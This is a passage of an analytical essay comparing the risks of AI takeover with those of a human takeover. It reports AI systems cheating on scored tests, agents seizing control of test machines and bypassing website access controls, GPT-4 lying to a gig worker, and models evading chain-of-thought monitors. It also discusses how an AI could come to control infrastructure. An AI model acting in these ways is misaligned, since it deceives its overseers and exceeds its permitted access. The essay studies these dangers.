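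The correlation may differ between humans and machines. Among humans it may be high, since Davidson expects people who grab absolute power to be self-obsessed and have dark triad traits. Among machines it is unknown. Developers might fail specifically at instilling restraint, for example because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve if nobody can stop you. Or they might fail to instil any of the values they intended, because their training methods do not work on very capable systems.

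He also thinks people are more likely than machines to be sadistic or vengeful. A machine with strange goals might kill everyone in its way, but it would have no reason to make them suffer first. In favour of human tyrants, he argues that callous people often do harm to get ahead, and someone who already ruled a world of limitless wealth would have less reason to. Stalin's record gives some reason to doubt this, since he had beaten his main rivals by 1929 but his worst purges came in 1937 and 1938.

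Davidson's remaining reason, which he considers very important, is that a human ruler might be incompetent. A ruler in control of advanced technology might have to deal with threats and binding commitments from other powerful agents, and one mistake could do enormous harm. Any AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely clever, so he expects it to avoid such mistakes. But he concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. This reason is therefore weaker than he suggests, since his human ruler would already have used AI's help to take over.

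He also admits a weakness in his case. His good opinion of AI comes from systems that developers had trained largely to be pleasant and honest. He expected future systems to spend much more of their training on automatically scored tasks, which reward efficiency and persistence whether or not the system is kind. An AI with such drives might fill the future with activity that humans would consider almost worthless.

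### What his critics say

Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where the comments contain most of the good objections. One reader wrote that the arguments left him thinking a human takeover would probably be better.

The most important objection is that the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that took over would probably be fairly nice. If it is hard, a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns a high score and keeps the developers from changing it, so that behaviour would not be evidence of its values. One commenter therefore expects the goals of any AI capable of taking over to be more or less random, and says he would not think worse of them if it did take over.

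This challenges the assumption that machines have better values than humans on average. If the machines' mean score were −3 instead of 1, with the standard deviation still at 3, 63 percent of them would seize power, and those that did would average −4.8. The details of restraint would matter little, because even the average machine would be worse than the humans who seize power.

Another commenter argues that a machine is much more likely than a person to cause extinction, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while many possible machine goals would lead to extinction as a side effect. Beyond food and safety, most of what people want involves other people, so even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs some people to survive.

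A third participant replies that no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else. Conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine that suited him better, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The first commenter answers that even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors' descendants might one day recover.

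The objection is convincing about extinction, but it doesn't settle which takeover would be worse overall. A machine seems more likely to kill everyone, while a human seems more likely to keep people alive and make them suffer. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome should therefore fear the machine more, but anyone who thinks endless torture would be worse than death has a reason to agree with Davidson, even if his critics are right about indifferent machines.

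Alignment research makes the most difference when success and failure are close, so anyone funding it should compare a world in which alignment narrowly succeeded with one in which it narrowly failed. An AI from a narrow failure would be more likely to keep some human values than an AI whose developers had not tried to align it. The outcome of a narrow success would depend on which humans were in charge, and Davidson's warnings about them would still apply.

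### How AI systems behaved in 2026

When Davidson wrote in early 2025, people knew AI systems mainly from conversation. We now know much more about how they behave on scored tasks. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives the highest rates, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI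 model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench found a similar range in October, from 11 percent for Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok.

Companies made these systems in broadly similar ways, so the very large differences between them give some support to the view that machine values vary widely. The low scores are impressive, but an agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of its opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

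Cheating on a test is very different from seizing power, and the CheatBench researchers had not told the systems to leave the answer files alone. It would help to know how many people would look at them in the same situation. A system's conduct can also vary greatly between kinds of task. 24tv.ua reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5 percent of CheatBench's game tasks and on all of its complex reports and knowledge questions. The table's single score for a machine's values is therefore a considerable simplification.

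In comparing human and machine values, it matters whether a system that learns to cheat becomes worse in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, from 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. The model became generally immoral, recommending theft as a way to make money and choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be good news, because training a model to be good in one way might also make it better in others.

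In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on scored tasks chosen as the worst they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily when it had a test to pass. Otherwise it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in other ways too, by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

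Astral Codex Ten finds this very slightly reassuring, because the damage seems to stay within scored tasks. But AI systems do a good deal of scored work, which makes this less comforting. A system might well take over while doing a job, and if that job resembled a graded test, the kindness it shows in conversation might have no effect on how it acts.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models which learned to cheat also became more misaligned in general, unless the researchers took precautions. Training the models on tasks that were hard to cheat on helped. So did "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that cheating doesn't teach it to be dishonest elsewhere.

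A third precaution failed. The researchers trained models on invented documents to give them a belief that should have had the same protective effect. In tests, the models behaved as if they held the belief, but learning to cheat still made them worse in general. This should worry anyone who hopes to give machines good values by teaching them the right ideas.

### Christiano's warning about scores

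Paul Christiano thinks these problems could end in an AI takeover. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

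Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises the argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. This is a reason for caution about Gray Swan's lowest rates, since a model that has learned to hide its cheating could get the same result as one that has stopped.

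Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and ended up in control of the computers running their test. He says they followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. They mainly lacked a view of humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely.

Those gaps are large, since cheating on a test does not necessarily imply a desire for political power. Christiano argues that they could close as systems become more capable, because an agent that cares about its score has a reason to control whoever awards the score and to stop anyone who might switch the agent off. The incident shows that agents will take over computers to pass a test, but not that they would take on a government for the same reason.

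His estimates are also less precise than the headlines made them seem. He told his audience that any figure would be a subjective opinion, and that the risk would be roughly a coin flip if companies developed AI in the fastest and easiest way. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Even 4 percent is alarming for an event that could kill most people.

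The machine he describes would care only about its score. It would have no desire for revenge and take no pleasure in suffering, so Davidson is probably right that it would be less likely than a human tyrant to torture anyone. But it would lack the kindness Davidson hoped for, and once it controlled the score, it would have no reason to value people at all. The evidence from 2026 therefore makes extinction through indifference look more plausible and weakens the claim that AI systems are nicer than we are.

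### If the human is enhanced

Davidson does not consider a takeover by enhanced people, which would change several parts of his argument. An enhanced ruler would presumably make fewer disastrous mistakes, so his point about incompetence would weaken further. His points about sadism and revenge would still apply, and a sadistic ruler would be harder to escape if he were more intelligent.

Enhancement might also change how many people would seize power. If the method disturbed people's temperaments, as Yudkowsky feared in 2008, their values might vary more. Raising the standard deviation of human values from 1 to 1.5 would increase the share of people below the cutoff of −2 from 2.3 percent to 9 percent and lower that group's average from −2.4 to −2.7. Even if nobody's values changed, greater ability might raise the cutoff from −2 to −1.5, because people who are more likely to succeed need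 less ruthlessness to try. Nearly three times as many people would then seize power, though they would be less bad on average, at about −1.9.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions would work against these effects. Slow, modest gains should keep the spread small and give everyone else time to notice if it grew. A good institution should lower the cutoff, because only the most ruthless members would attempt a coup that was likely to fail. Choosing altruistic people should raise the average. If the chosen people's values were one standard deviation better than average and varied as much as everyone else's, the share who would seize power would fall from 2.3 percent to 0.13 percent.

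The weak point in choosing visibly altruistic people for enhancement is that anyone who wanted power would have a strong reason to look altruistic to the selection committee, just as a model in training gets a high score for looking good. But the committee would have better evidence than an AI developer does. It could look at how a 40-year-old had behaved for decades before anyone thought of offering enhancement as a prize, including towards people who could do nothing in return.

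Most of that advantage disappears if the only method that works is a genetic change at conception, the method Benson-Tilsen has most confidence in. An embryo has no record of conduct. The organisers could choose altruistic parents, but children resemble their parents only weakly in personality. If values are inherited to about the same extent, parents one standard deviation better than average would have children about 0.3 standard deviations better. The share who would seize power would then fall from 2.3 percent to 1.1 percent, which is useful but far less than the seventeenfold reduction from choosing adults.

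Very large gains in intelligence would remove another advantage of human values. The best reason in the table to prefer them is that we know roughly how much they vary, but we know this from people within the existing range of intelligence. Nobody has met a person with an IQ of 205, let alone enough such people to estimate how much their values vary. Such a person would still have human parents and a human childhood, so their values would probably be less strange than a machine's. But a funder who supported gains of that size would be guessing at the variation, much as AI developers do now.

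## Whether machines still depend on human operators

An AI that did not care about people might still have to keep them alive, because they run the power stations, mines and factories it needs to keep working. This is the best argument for treating machines as the lesser danger, and it is sound for the AI systems of 2026 when the danger is extinction. It will no longer hold once machines can do this work. Even now, an AI's dependence on people protects them much less if it wants to rule them than if it wants to kill them.

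### Why killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that humans and a very capable AI could both lose a conflict. If everyone in a society like ours suddenly died, nobody would be left to run the grid or make spare parts, and the AI would soon fail too. The group was replying to Yudkowsky, who had compared losing such a conflict to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

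An AI might try to avoid depending on human operators by learning to do all the work itself. But until it had practised, it would be relying on untested skills for its future. Better robot hands would not be enough, since nearly all humans have excellent hands and very few could repair a chip-making machine. If the AI practised first, people would probably notice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to spot an AI running its own chip factory than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the experts to work for it, but it would need all the relevant ones to cooperate, and they are scattered around the world.

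The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive. Some human murderers kill themselves afterwards, and an AI might also destroy itself along with everyone else. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. This is fair, but the argument then applies only to an AI that acts sensibly, and a badly trained one might not.

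One commenter complains that the essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and argues that anyone seriously trying to solve it would find partial solutions. To judge that complaint, we need to know which parts of the system would fail first.

### From a data centre to a chip factory

The table shows how long equipment might keep working if everyone vanished tonight and left the machines running. The lifetime of AI chips comes from AI Impacts. The other times are rough estimates based on how such equipment normally operates, because nobody has ever left all of it unattended.

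| Part of the chain | What people do for it | How long it might run without them |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's backup power | Refuel the diesel generators | Minutes on batteries, then a few days on diesel |
| Electricity grid | Balance supply and demand, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks, depending on the region |
| Spare parts | Make and fit fans, pumps, switches and transformers | Months to a few years on existing stocks, if robots could fit them |
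| AI chips | Replace the ones that fail | 5 to 7 years, with power and cooling |
| Chip factory | Deliver chemicals, adjust and repair the machines | Hours to days |

The power grid would be the first serious problem for machines without human operators. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not react when power lines sagged into trees and switched off. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. An AI could do much of an operator's job, which is largely watching screens and sending commands, but it would need robots to cut down a tree or deliver coal.

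An AI that had prepared for this could last much longer. With its own solar panels and batteries, a small data centre might keep running for years after the grid failed. The AI could also run only a tenth of its chips at a time and store the rest. If each chip lasts six years in use, the supply could last as much as 60 years, assuming that chips keep well in storage. The AI would still need robots to swap the chips and clean the panels. So the commenter is partly right, because killing everyone would not necessarily shut the AI down immediately. But its supply of chips would keep shrinking, and it could not grow.

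To grow, an AI system would need new chips, which are among the hardest things to make. Globaïa, which maps AI's physical supply chain, counts 109 stages across 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Chip factories are also delicate. In 2018, a power cut of about half an hour at a Samsung factory in South Korea ruined tens of thousands of silicon wafers.

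### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, researchers at the American institute RAND examined whether AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They did not examine whether an AI would want to do so. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

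They found that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because there are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was a more plausible way to cause extinction, but one that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

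The third method was to manufacture greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tons could make the Earth too hot for people to live on, although the AI would have to hide an enormous industrial project from the people carrying it out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, but the team could not say how an AI would help bring it about.

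The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The fourth is the dependence argument again. According to the report, once enough people had died in the disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", leaving the AI unable to kill the survivors.

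An AI doesn't need to meet the first requirement, the objective of killing everyone, if it controls enough industry to ruin the planet as a side effect. For example, it could cover the farmland with factories, which is not one of the three methods of attack the study looked at.

Critics of the study also point out that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of nearly 9 million, surrendered within a day. An AI that gained control in a similar way could order people to build whatever it still lacked. It could then spend decades making itself independent of them before deciding whether to keep them alive.

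The most serious objection to relying on machines' dependence on people is that an AI might no longer need people's work by the time it had a reason to kill them all. During the takeover, it would need their work and have no such reason. RAND's findings are good evidence that a sudden extinction would be very difficult to cause, but they provide little evidence about a slow one that begins with a loss of control.

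### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, offered a precise way to ask how long machines would need people in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots supporting them that could together keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

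This is a demanding standard. The AI systems would have to repair everything that broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers and build power plants to run them. As old sources of materials ran out, they would have to find new ones. They would also have to survive rare disasters such as severe solar storms. An AI that knew how to run a power station would not count until it had robots there to do the work. Cotra expected the delay between having the knowledge and having the robots to be short, because automating would save companies so much money. She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

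In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without any human help, however slowly and badly. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even the first stage. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but without people the fields would produce nothing.

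An industry with very few workers may still depend on them, but machines don't have to match human workers to do without them. Cotra's example illustrates both points, which people often get wrong. A factory that has automated 99 percent of its work may still stop completely if nobody does the other 1 percent. To survive without people, though, machines only have to be adequate throughout the supply chain. Their economy could be wasteful and badly run, as long as it builds new equipment slightly faster than the old equipment breaks.

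### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks Cotra's timing is much too early. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

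Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether today's robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, but it is hard for a robot to pick up a delicate object without crushing it.

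*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers some good evidence for Cotra's side. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. If a human brain can do skilled work with such crude tools, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well.

Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body heals its own cuts and can work for decades. Lee also thinks companies will usually choose a cheap specialised machine working with a person over a humanoid robot. If a fixed robot arm can do 90 percent of a job, it is easier to pay someone to put a box of parts next to it than to build a robot that can walk over and fetch them.

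Experience with other robots makes him even more cautious. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose robots were already delivering lunches around a university campus, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He expects the move from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

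They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because the chip shortage makes it so profitable. If they don't, future systems might be clever enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

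Her reply is reasonable for an AI that learns while people are still around to correct it. But an AI that had killed everyone would have to learn before its chips wore out. If restarting the factories took 20 years, an AI that used all its chips at once would run out of working chips long before it succeeded, while one that rationed them might survive.

Cotra adds that robots may not be the only route, since very capable AI might design tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. There is very little evidence about this possibility, which is a reason to be more uncertain in both directions.

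Lee has good reason to be sceptical about robots, and Cotra's case depends on AI continuing to improve as quickly as it has recently. But their disagreement matters less for this comparison than it seems to. On Benson-Tilsen's optimistic schedule, the first genetically enhanced adults would start work 20 to 30 years after funding began. Machines will probably be able to do without people before then if Cotra is right, and there is a small chance that they will even if Lee is right.

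### How quickly robots could multiply

The number of robots is easier to calculate than their quality. If production grows at a steady rate, then

years needed = doubling time in years × log₂(target output / present output)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million means multiplying output by 10,000, which takes 13.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is about 13 years. The target is enormous, but Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes that the world already makes about 90 million cars a year, and that a car weighs nearly 20 times as much as a robot.

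| Robots made in the first year | Years to reach 100 million a year, doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 50,000 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| 500,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The doubling time of robot production matters much more than the starting point. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They do not expect this pace to last, because small numbers are easy to double and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

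Denain and Rivière also found that the first parts to run out would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes only enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they are much easier to make than chips. If useful robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that ordinary people run the factories. Robots that could build other robots would speed up production later.

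Market analysts expect slower growth. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects about 510,000 in 2030. The first forecast implies that production doubles every 16 months. If that rate continued, production would reach 100 million a year in about 2040.

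Self-sufficient AI might not need that many robots. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes the work of tens of millions of people. If companies make 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made about 50 million by the end of 2035. That fits her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI, but only if each robot can replace a person and none wears out.

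Binder's figures can be used to estimate how durable the robots would have to be. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If nearly all of the $30,000 ultimately pays for labour, in the robot factory or at its suppliers, each robot takes about 1,000 hours of labour to make at that wage. A robot that wore out after a week, or 168 hours, could never do enough work to replace itself. One that lasted five years would need to spend only about 2 percent of its life doing so. Lee is therefore right to care so much about repairs, although a robot that needed just one new motor every week would be far less of a problem than one that needed replacing.

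If robots did become good and durable enough, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Binder calculated this from American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. He is not worried that a few tasks might resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This is a good reply to doubts that the economy could grow so fast. But as long as that one task needed people, an AI couldn't get rid of them without stopping the whole economy.

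### What robots could do by late 2026

Production has grown faster than one doubling a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and forecast over 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

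Few of these robots do the kind of work AI depends on. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots between them. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, but that figure may well include entertainment robots, such as those hired to dance in shopping centres. In December, IT Home quoted a Counterpoint analyst who said that factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The analyst expected clearer growth in those uses in the first half of 2027.

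Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) lends some support to Cotra's view. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, took about four months to get its first robot workstation running on a real production line, but only one or two weeks to set up each later one. We would expect this if the difficult part is teaching the robot, because engineers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others.

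Other evidence supports Lee. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but shipped roughly 150, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). AgiBot says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype, manufacturing it in quantity and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges".

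Robot shipments are a poor measure of whether machines can do without people, because they leave out how long a robot runs between repairs and who repairs it. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count how many people it needs and track that number as it falls. A funder could pay for this study now, and it would be more useful than another forecast of robot sales.

### Needing workers is different from obeying them

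Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. The Spartans of ancient Greece depended on the helots, a subject people who greatly outnumbered them, for food. In theory this gave the helots a strong bargaining position, but they farmed for the Spartans for about three centuries, and many became free only when an army from Thebes invaded. A worker who refuses alone is easy to punish. Being needed gives workers power only if they can refuse together and know what they are being asked to do.

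Many of the people helping an AI would not know what they were working on. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them didn't know what they were making until the United States had used it. An AI could also split up its projects and pay people to do each part. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, asked a gig worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

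Many delivery drivers and warehouse workers already take orders from software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which automated managers hire people through gig platforms and send instructions to their phones about which boxes to move and where, until robots can do the job more cheaply. Cotra and Lee discuss a more extreme version, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

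Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an arrangement would need. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is so spread out. For example, if an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery fails.

The type of worker matters at least as much as the number. An AI that needed 10 million unskilled people would need only one person in 820 worldwide, and it could choose whoever was cheapest, most frightened or most enthusiastic. If it instead needed 5,000 of the 20,000 engineers who understand a particular machine, it would have to win over a quarter of them, and they would be much better placed to notice and refuse. The earpiece would take away the engineers' bargaining power long before the AI could do without people. Cotra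 also worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for a takeover.

People also come to depend on the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that as companies hand more work to AI to keep up with their competitors, switching it off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. A strike that stopped the data centres might then also stop hospitals and food deliveries, and the strikers would suffer along with everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly add that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, since they may keep the right to decide and a practical way to replace the AI. But people can easily lose both through neglect.

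An AI that still needs millions of human workers has a reason to keep them fed and healthy, and the workers have some chance of regaining control while it depends on them. But that reason weakens as automation spreads. Binder compares the result to states funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

### Enhanced people on their own

Enhanced people would also depend on everyone else for most of what makes modern life comfortable. A cohort of 49,000 could not run a chip industry, and even Iceland, with nearly 400,000 people, imports its cars and computers. People with brain implants would be especially dependent, because somebody has to make and replace the implants.

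Genetically enhanced people, though, would need much less than an AI does just to survive. They could farm, mend their own tools and have children. If both parents were enhanced, the children would inherit much of the advantage without laboratory help. Vermeer's estimate that a few thousand survivors could revive the species applies to them as well. On this count, machines are the smaller threat at present, because an enhanced group, unlike today's AI, could outlive the rest of humanity.

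Enhanced humans would still find it extremely difficult to kill everyone else, and would gain very little by it. They would face the problem RAND described of reaching isolated communities. They could not use gases that made the planet uninhabitable, and an engineered disease might kill them too. Most would have unenhanced parents, brothers and sisters. A group that succeeded would lose its hospitals and most of its technology, and would probably have to live much as people did before the industrial revolution.

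A population of 49,000 people would also recover slowly. If each couple had four surviving children and a generation lasted 30 years, it would take about 230 years to reach 10 million. A self-sufficient AI that doubled its robots every year could increase their number by the same proportion in less than eight years.

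## Whether a dangerous group or machine could be noticed and corrected

Machines could multiply far faster than enhanced people, but this matters less if someone notices a dangerous machine early and can stop it. Millidge thinks machines are much easier to correct. He lists six things that developers can do with an AI and nobody can do with a person: know how its mind works, read its reasoning, control what it learns, pause or restore it, edit it directly, and copy it exactly. All six advantages are real, but in 2026 most are less reliable than he suggests, and people are subject to some checks that don't apply to machines.

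### Knowing how the mind works

Developers know an AI's learning procedure, training data and rewards, while neuroscientists have no comparably complete knowledge of the brain. A laboratory trying to make enhanced people kinder would also need to know how thousands of genetic differences affect personality, and each experiment would take about 20 years.

But developers choose how a model learns, not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on what happens inside these systems and concludes that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. Even small networks are hard to explain. In 2023 one team explained how some networks had learned a kind of algebra. A second team showed in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that the second team's account was incomplete too. The best commercial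 models are vastly larger. If researchers examined 30 percent of a model's workings and found no sign of deception, the other 70 percent might still contain it.

We understand other people partly from our own experience, not only from science. A teacher can often guess why a pupil is lying, because the teacher was once a child with similar motives. Such experience would help less with someone whose IQ was 205, but it would still help more than it would with a machine.

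### Reading its reasoning

Many AI systems reason in writing before they act, and developers can read this text, called a chain of thought. Nobody can read a person's thoughts this way. Brain scanners pick up only crude signals, and people know when they are being scanned. Trying to detect lies by watching and listening to someone is little better than guessing. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the judgements of about 24,000 people who had tried to tell lies from truth and found that they were right 54 percent of the time.

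So Millidge's claim is strongest here, but this advantage is shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that monitoring works only if five conditions are met. The model must need to write down its reasoning when a problem is hard, people must be able to read what it writes, and the text must match what the model is really computing. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

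In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing anything down. Google DeepMind reported a milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes escaped detection when testers told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

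Millidge also says that monitoring doesn't interfere with an AI's thinking, because the AI doesn't have to know about it. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much less. Developers could choose not to tell a model that it is monitored, but models learn from public text, which includes many articles about how companies monitor them.

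Even honest-looking text can leave out what influenced a model's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged being influenced. When a model's private reasoning acknowledged the hint, its final answer left it out 55 percent of the time. In about 12 percent of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

Researchers can also look beyond a model's text by training a second model to describe the first one's internal activity in words, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that the second model may learn not to report some of that activity. Asking the model directly is no substitute. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers questioned a version of the Llama model that had been trained to have a hidden objective, and its answers about itself were unreliable.

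### Controlling what it learns

Developers choose an AI's training material and can keep the AI in a simulated world for as long as they like, while parents and schools have much less control over a child. Millidge points out that children often recognise propaganda and conclude the opposite of what the teacher intended.

Control over a machine's training is useful only if the training rewards the right behavior. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal model that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI grading the work did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that such mistakes teach models to cheat, because a scoring program that misses the cheating still rewards it.

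Teachers reward cheating by accident too, but a child has dozens of teachers, and few of them make the same mistake. An automated grader can repeat a mistake thousands of times, and whatever the model learns from it ends up in every copy.

### Pausing, restoring and editing

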